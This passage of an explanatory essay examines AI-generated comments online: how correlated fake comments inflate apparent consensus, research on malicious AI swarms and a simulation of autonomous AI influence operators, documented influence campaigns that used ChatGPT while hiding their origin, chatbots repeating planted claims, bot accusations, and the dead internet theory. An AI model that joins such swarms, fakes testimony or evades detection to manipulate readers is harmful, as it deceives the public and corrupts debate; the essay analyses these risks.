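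A browser extension could avoid part of that trade-off. Researchers could recruit Reddit users who agree that the extension may change which labels they see, and hide the "[App]" label from a random half of them for several months. All the volunteers would read real threads with real bots, and the researchers would not need a detector to identify the automated accounts. They could compare how often each half replied to the bots, voted for their comments or followed their advice. Volunteers would know that a label might be missing, which could make them warier than other users.

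## What uncertainty about who is human does to trust and public debate

The homeowner who asked whether a heat pump is worth the money can use the replies in different ways. One reply may contain the argument that a poorly insulated house needs a larger pump. The neighbour's account of two winters is first-hand testimony. The homeowner may also count the favourable replies and treat them as a rough sample of owners' opinions.

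Readers can judge an argument by its reasoning, whoever wrote it, but testimony is worthless if a language model invented it. Counting opinions also works only if each one comes from a different person.

Uncertainty about who is human can also affect how readers judge arguments. Arguments usually depend on facts that readers accept on trust, and software can write 20 reasonable arguments for one side in a minute. A reader who sees only three for the other side may wrongly conclude that its case is weak.

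A low rate of AI-generated comments across a platform gives readers little reason to trust its product recommendations, because marketers put their comments where readers are deciding what to buy. Suppose AI wrote 20 of the 1,000 comments in a home-heating community, or 2%. If 40 comments recommend a particular thermostat and AI wrote 15 of them, more than a third of the recommendations are fake.

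### How many opinions 50 comments represent

Fifty comments tell a reader less about public opinion if they depend on one another. Let r be the average correlation between the opinions in any two comments, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. If a single opinion has variance σ², the average of n opinions has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The average of m independent opinions has variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that would be equally informative:

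effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 50 comments and a correlation of 0.1, that is 50 ÷ 5.9, or about 8.5.

| Correlation | 50 comments count as | 500 comments count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 25 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

If comments have a correlation of r with one another, they carry no more information than 1 ÷ r independent comments, however many there are. At a correlation of 0.1, a million comments carry less information than ten independent ones.

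Comment sections were always poor opinion polls, because commenters aren't a random sample and their comments are correlated, since they read the same news and each other's replies. But an operator with a language model can add a lot of correlation that readers can't see. Suppose 30 people comment independently and one operator posts another 20 comments that all express the same opinion. As a sample of opinion, the 50 comments are only as informative as about 5.8 independent ones, whereas a reader who could spot the fakes and ignore them would have 30.

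The operator also chooses which side to support. If the 30 people are evenly split and all 20 fakes are favourable, 70% of the comments will be favourable. The template bots of the 2010s could also do this, but people could recognise them by their identical wording.

A thread can appear to contain more independent opinions than it does, even when nobody is being dishonest. If 20 members ask the same chatbot about heat pumps and paste in its answers, their 20 comments may add only one opinion.

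Knowing that a person wrote a post isn't always enough to trust it, either. *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) reports that after X began showing the countries that accounts operate from, "MAGA Nation", with nearly 400,000 followers, was listed in Eastern Europe, and "Republicans Against Trump", with almost a million, in Austria. Readers who had assumed these accounts were run from the United States had reason to reconsider, although an American abroad could run such an account, and the listing doesn't reveal whether AI wrote its posts.

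### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026) that AI could fake public agreement on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

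Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI-controlled accounts would destroy the independence that makes a crowd's judgment useful. Thousands of accounts could appear to reach the same conclusion separately, and people often adjust their opinions to what others seem to think. Earlier operations had less reach. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some of the cost and speed limits that held back human operators.

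The threat so far is mostly a forecast. In a follow-up about Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They distinguish four levels of capability:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | People use AI to write, translate or vary messages |
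| Coordinated personas | Accounts keep distinct identities, but people largely direct them |
| Adaptive campaigns | Agents change messages and targets in response to reactions, with less supervision |
| Goal-revising swarms | Agents also change their intermediate goals and divide up the work themselves |

The documented campaigns that involve comments belong near the top of the table, among the less capable systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write comments for Substack, X, LinkedIn and other platforms, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. They promoted a supposed community of experts whose website was mostly copied articles. Typical posts got few views, although some of the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

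AI-generated text doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and OpenAI found no evidence that it spread meaningfully beyond the campaign's own accounts. The other attacked US tariffs, and OpenAI says most of its posts got little or no engagement. In another OpenAI report, some posts from a single batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none.

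These reports may be too reassuring, because OpenAI can only catch operators who use its models. A careful group running an open model on its own computers wouldn't appear in them. A co-author of the swarm paper wrote in Stuff (2026) that Botometer, a tool that scores how automated a Twitter account looks, couldn't tell some AI-run accounts from human ones.

Researchers at the USC Information Sciences Institute ran a simulation in which ten AI influence operators, placed among 40 simulated ordinary users, coordinated without human direction. The researchers got consistent results with 500 agents. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't establish whether real people would believe the operators or whether a platform would catch them.

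Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect the first operations to be mixed, with people contributing local knowledge and trusted accounts and AI providing volume and translation. Their African cases also show how a fake consensus could reach people who never read it online. Only an estimated 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, but they include many journalists and officials, who might mistake online agreement for national opinion and repeat it on the radio. Because models are weak in many African languages, convincing fakes are harder to produce in them, but also harder for software to detect.

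Bots can fake agreement without posting comments. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of false posts before the US midterm elections.

### Planted recommendations

A fake recommendation on Reddit may reach more people through a chatbot than through the original thread. For example, a marketer posing as a satisfied customer might recommend a thermostat, and a chatbot might then tell someone shopping for one that Reddit users like that model. Readers of the thread can check the account's profile, but a chatbot's summary may leave out even the username.

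There is evidence for separate parts of this circle. On November 2, 2026, Novaknown found a seller offering custom comments from established Reddit accounts for 20 cents each. Another seller offered accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents each. These advertised prices don't show how many comments the sellers delivered or how many got past Reddit's filters.

OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have deals to use Reddit's content, and Reddit is among the sources chatbots cite most often, according to a Bloomberg report in the Deccan Chronicle. The startup ReachLLM says ChatGPT cited some of its posts within a day, but it sells this service, so it has a reason to advertise success.

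The clearest case of AI tools repeating a planted claim involved a Senate race in Texas. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. A chatbot could repeat a false product review from a Reddit comment in the same way.

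Nobody appears to have publicly traced a recommendation from a marketer through a chatbot to a buyer, so it is unclear how often this happens or how much it affects what people buy.

Someone might also paste a chatbot's answer containing the planted recommendation into another Reddit thread, where a different chatbot could treat it as a second customer's recommendation. One invented experience would then look like two independent ones. This is plausible, since people do paste chatbot answers into threads, but it is speculation.

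### "Bot" as an insult

Warnings about bots also give people an excuse to dismiss anyone they disagree with. Many Americans sincerely worry that data centres will raise their electricity bills, and after OpenAI's report, an opponent could dismiss them as Chinese bots. OpenAI itself has an interest in building more data centres, though it acknowledges that the campaign exploited existing public concerns.

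People were using "bot" as an insult well before ChatGPT. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, used a language model to find more than nine million bot accusations in English-language Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022. The words that people used most similarly to "bot" included "software" and "script" until 2016, and "troll", "idiot" and "moron" from 2017. Of the 20 largest groups of posts that drew accusations in 2021, 13 were about politics.

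More accusers didn't make an accusation much more reliable. Among accounts that at least two people had accused, the correlation between the number of accusers and the Botometer score was 0.23 before 2017 and 0.08 afterwards. Botometer makes mistakes too, but repeated accusations in a political argument are poor evidence that an account is a bot.

People now also accuse each other of using ChatGPT. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a short conversation in which one person says "this feels very chatgpt". Some students thought the speaker was dismissing or scolding the other person rather than commenting on how the text was written.

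Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that people who run fake accounts may even welcome having them exposed, because exposure leaves the public unsure whom to believe. Sincere commenters could become easier to dismiss even if the fake accounts persuade nobody.

### When people check for bots

People who privately check whether an account is a bot have less reason to perform for an audience than people who accuse someone in public. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied such checks in Botometer's records from September 2020 to June 2023. Most queries came from researchers or software, and removing these left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 Twitter accounts.

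The accounts that people checked with Botometer had a median age of nearly four years, compared with two for accounts in general, and almost four times as many followers. About 10% had automatically generated usernames, compared with 9% of other accounts. They therefore didn't fit the stereotype of a new profile with a string of numbers in its name. Political, promotional and cryptocurrency accounts were overrepresented. Fan accounts, which often post repetitively, were underrepresented, possibly because Botometer's English-speaking users came across fewer of them.

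People tended to check accounts when the accounts were unusually active. Sometimes many people became suspicious of the same account at once. Elmas counted 1,859 occasions when at least five people checked the same account on the same day, about 21 a month until September 2021 and 75 a month afterwards. In the largest, 217 people checked Elon Musk's account on August 5, 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over how many of its users were bots.

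Checks were more common in periods when more people searched Google for "twitter bots", but the two didn't rise and fall together from month to month. News about bots may therefore have raised general suspicion without prompting particular checks.

Most checks didn't find an obvious bot. Botometer gave 31.5% of the accounts a clearly human-like score and 16.5% a clearly bot-like one, with the rest in between. Among accounts that several people had checked on the same day, 28.3% had bot-like scores. The platform had suspended 22.3% of the accounts in this group by August 2026, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. Shared suspicion thus seems to be some evidence that an account is a bot, though a suspension doesn't prove that an account was automated.

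Botometer also let people say whether they thought an account was a bot. In about 62% of the 5,710 responses, they said it was human. Most who explained that answer said that the account was theirs, that they knew its owner or simply that they were human. A bot's operator could make the same claims, but an honest person may have no better evidence to offer.

These records end only seven months after ChatGPT's release. People may now suspect different accounts, and Botometer's scores are less reliable if AI-run accounts can pass as human.

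### Writers who change their style

A false accusation can be especially hard on people whose natural writing resembles what others expect from AI. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes an autistic professor accused of using AI for emails and an autistic student accused by a professor. The student thought her "formulaic" writing might be the reason. Individual cases can't show how much more often this happens to autistic people than to others.

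Some writers change how they write to avoid being suspected of using AI. In *I'm Deleting Substack Because of AI*, Lizabeth (2026) describes writing a post in a notes app that Substack's detector then flagged. Lizabeth shortened sentences and cut passages, but the detector still classed the text as 67% AI-generated. Months later, it classed the same text as entirely human. Another writer, in an account published by McGill University, describes giving up semicolons, frequent dashes and runs of long sentences.

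When some people drop a writing habit associated with AI, they can make things worse for those who keep it. Suppose 100 comments by different people and ten AI-generated ones contain a long dash, so AI wrote 9% of the comments with dashes. If 60 of the people stop using dashes, the share rises to 20%, and the other 40 look more suspicious without having changed anything. Spammers, meanwhile, can tell their models to leave dashes out.

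### People whom AI helps to take part

Suspicion also falls on people who need AI's help to join a discussion. A neighbour who has used a heat pump for two winters might have a chatbot correct the grammar of a comment about it. If the chatbot doesn't change the facts, the comment is as valuable as it was in imperfect English, and more people will probably read it. Even the paper warning about swarms says that openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency to take part in civic life.

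The experiments on writing tools described earlier offer some support for this, but they don't show how many people would speak up only because they had such help.

More participants don't necessarily provide more information if AI makes their opinions more alike. Suppose 30 people would comment anyway, with a correlation of 0.02 between their opinions. Their comments provide as much information as about 19 independent ones. If AI help brings in 20 more people and the correlation stays the same, this effective number rises to 25. If the tool also makes everyone's opinions more similar, raising the correlation to 0.05, the effective number falls to about 14. The gain from the extra people disappears at a correlation of roughly 0.033.

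That calculation doesn't account for who the newcomers are. If immigrants avoid a discussion of local housing because of their English, the discussion lacks opinions that fluent speakers can't supply, however many of them comment. A tool that corrects language without suggesting what to say would offer most of the benefit with less risk of making everyone agree.

### The dead internet theory

The "dead internet" theory is an extreme form of the fear of bots. An anonymous user posted its best-known version on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe in 2021. The user claimed that the internet had "died" around 2016 or 2017, that bots and AI now produced most of its content, and that governments and corporations were using this to manipulate the public.

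The dead internet theory's timing is wrong, because the bots of 2016 mostly repeated templates and could rarely keep up a conversation. There is also no good evidence of a common plan. The people behind AI-generated comments include spammers, rival governments and members who want help with their grammar, and platforms remove many of their accounts. Platforms can profit from fake activity that makes them look busier, which weakens their incentive to remove bots, but this doesn't show that they conspired to create them.

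People write most of the comments in the comment sections that researchers have measured, contrary to the claim that machines write most of what people read. AI-generated text is a small minority of longer Reddit replies and, even on LinkedIn, probably less than a third of longer comments. The claim that bots account for more than half of internet traffic is about page requests, not comments.

People haven't abandoned Reddit's advice communities either. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that AI-written posts there grew too little to hide a substantial decline in human-written ones, although the margin of error doesn't rule out such a decline.

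The dead internet theory, which holds that bots produce most online activity, has come closer to being true of individual conversations. One operator can now fill a thread with accounts that disagree, joke and answer questions, and a reader may have no reliable way to tell them from real people. Even if people write most comments, a reader can have good reason to doubt a particular one.

The belief that the internet is "dead", with bots producing most of its content, could also become more accurate if it drives people out of public discussions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect some people to retreat into private groups, or to trust only celebrities and verified accounts. If 98 people and two bots comment in a community and half the people leave, the bots' share of commenters rises from 2% to about 4%.

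Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, credits volunteer moderators with keeping AI content on Reddit and Wikipedia far below LinkedIn's level. Gilbert knows the work first-hand as a moderator of Reddit's r/AskHistorians, but LinkedIn has also promoted AI writing tools to people trying to advance their careers, which may explain some of the difference. If moderators account for much of it, Reddit's low rates depend on unpaid work that gets harder as AI-generated comments become easier to produce and more difficult to recognise.
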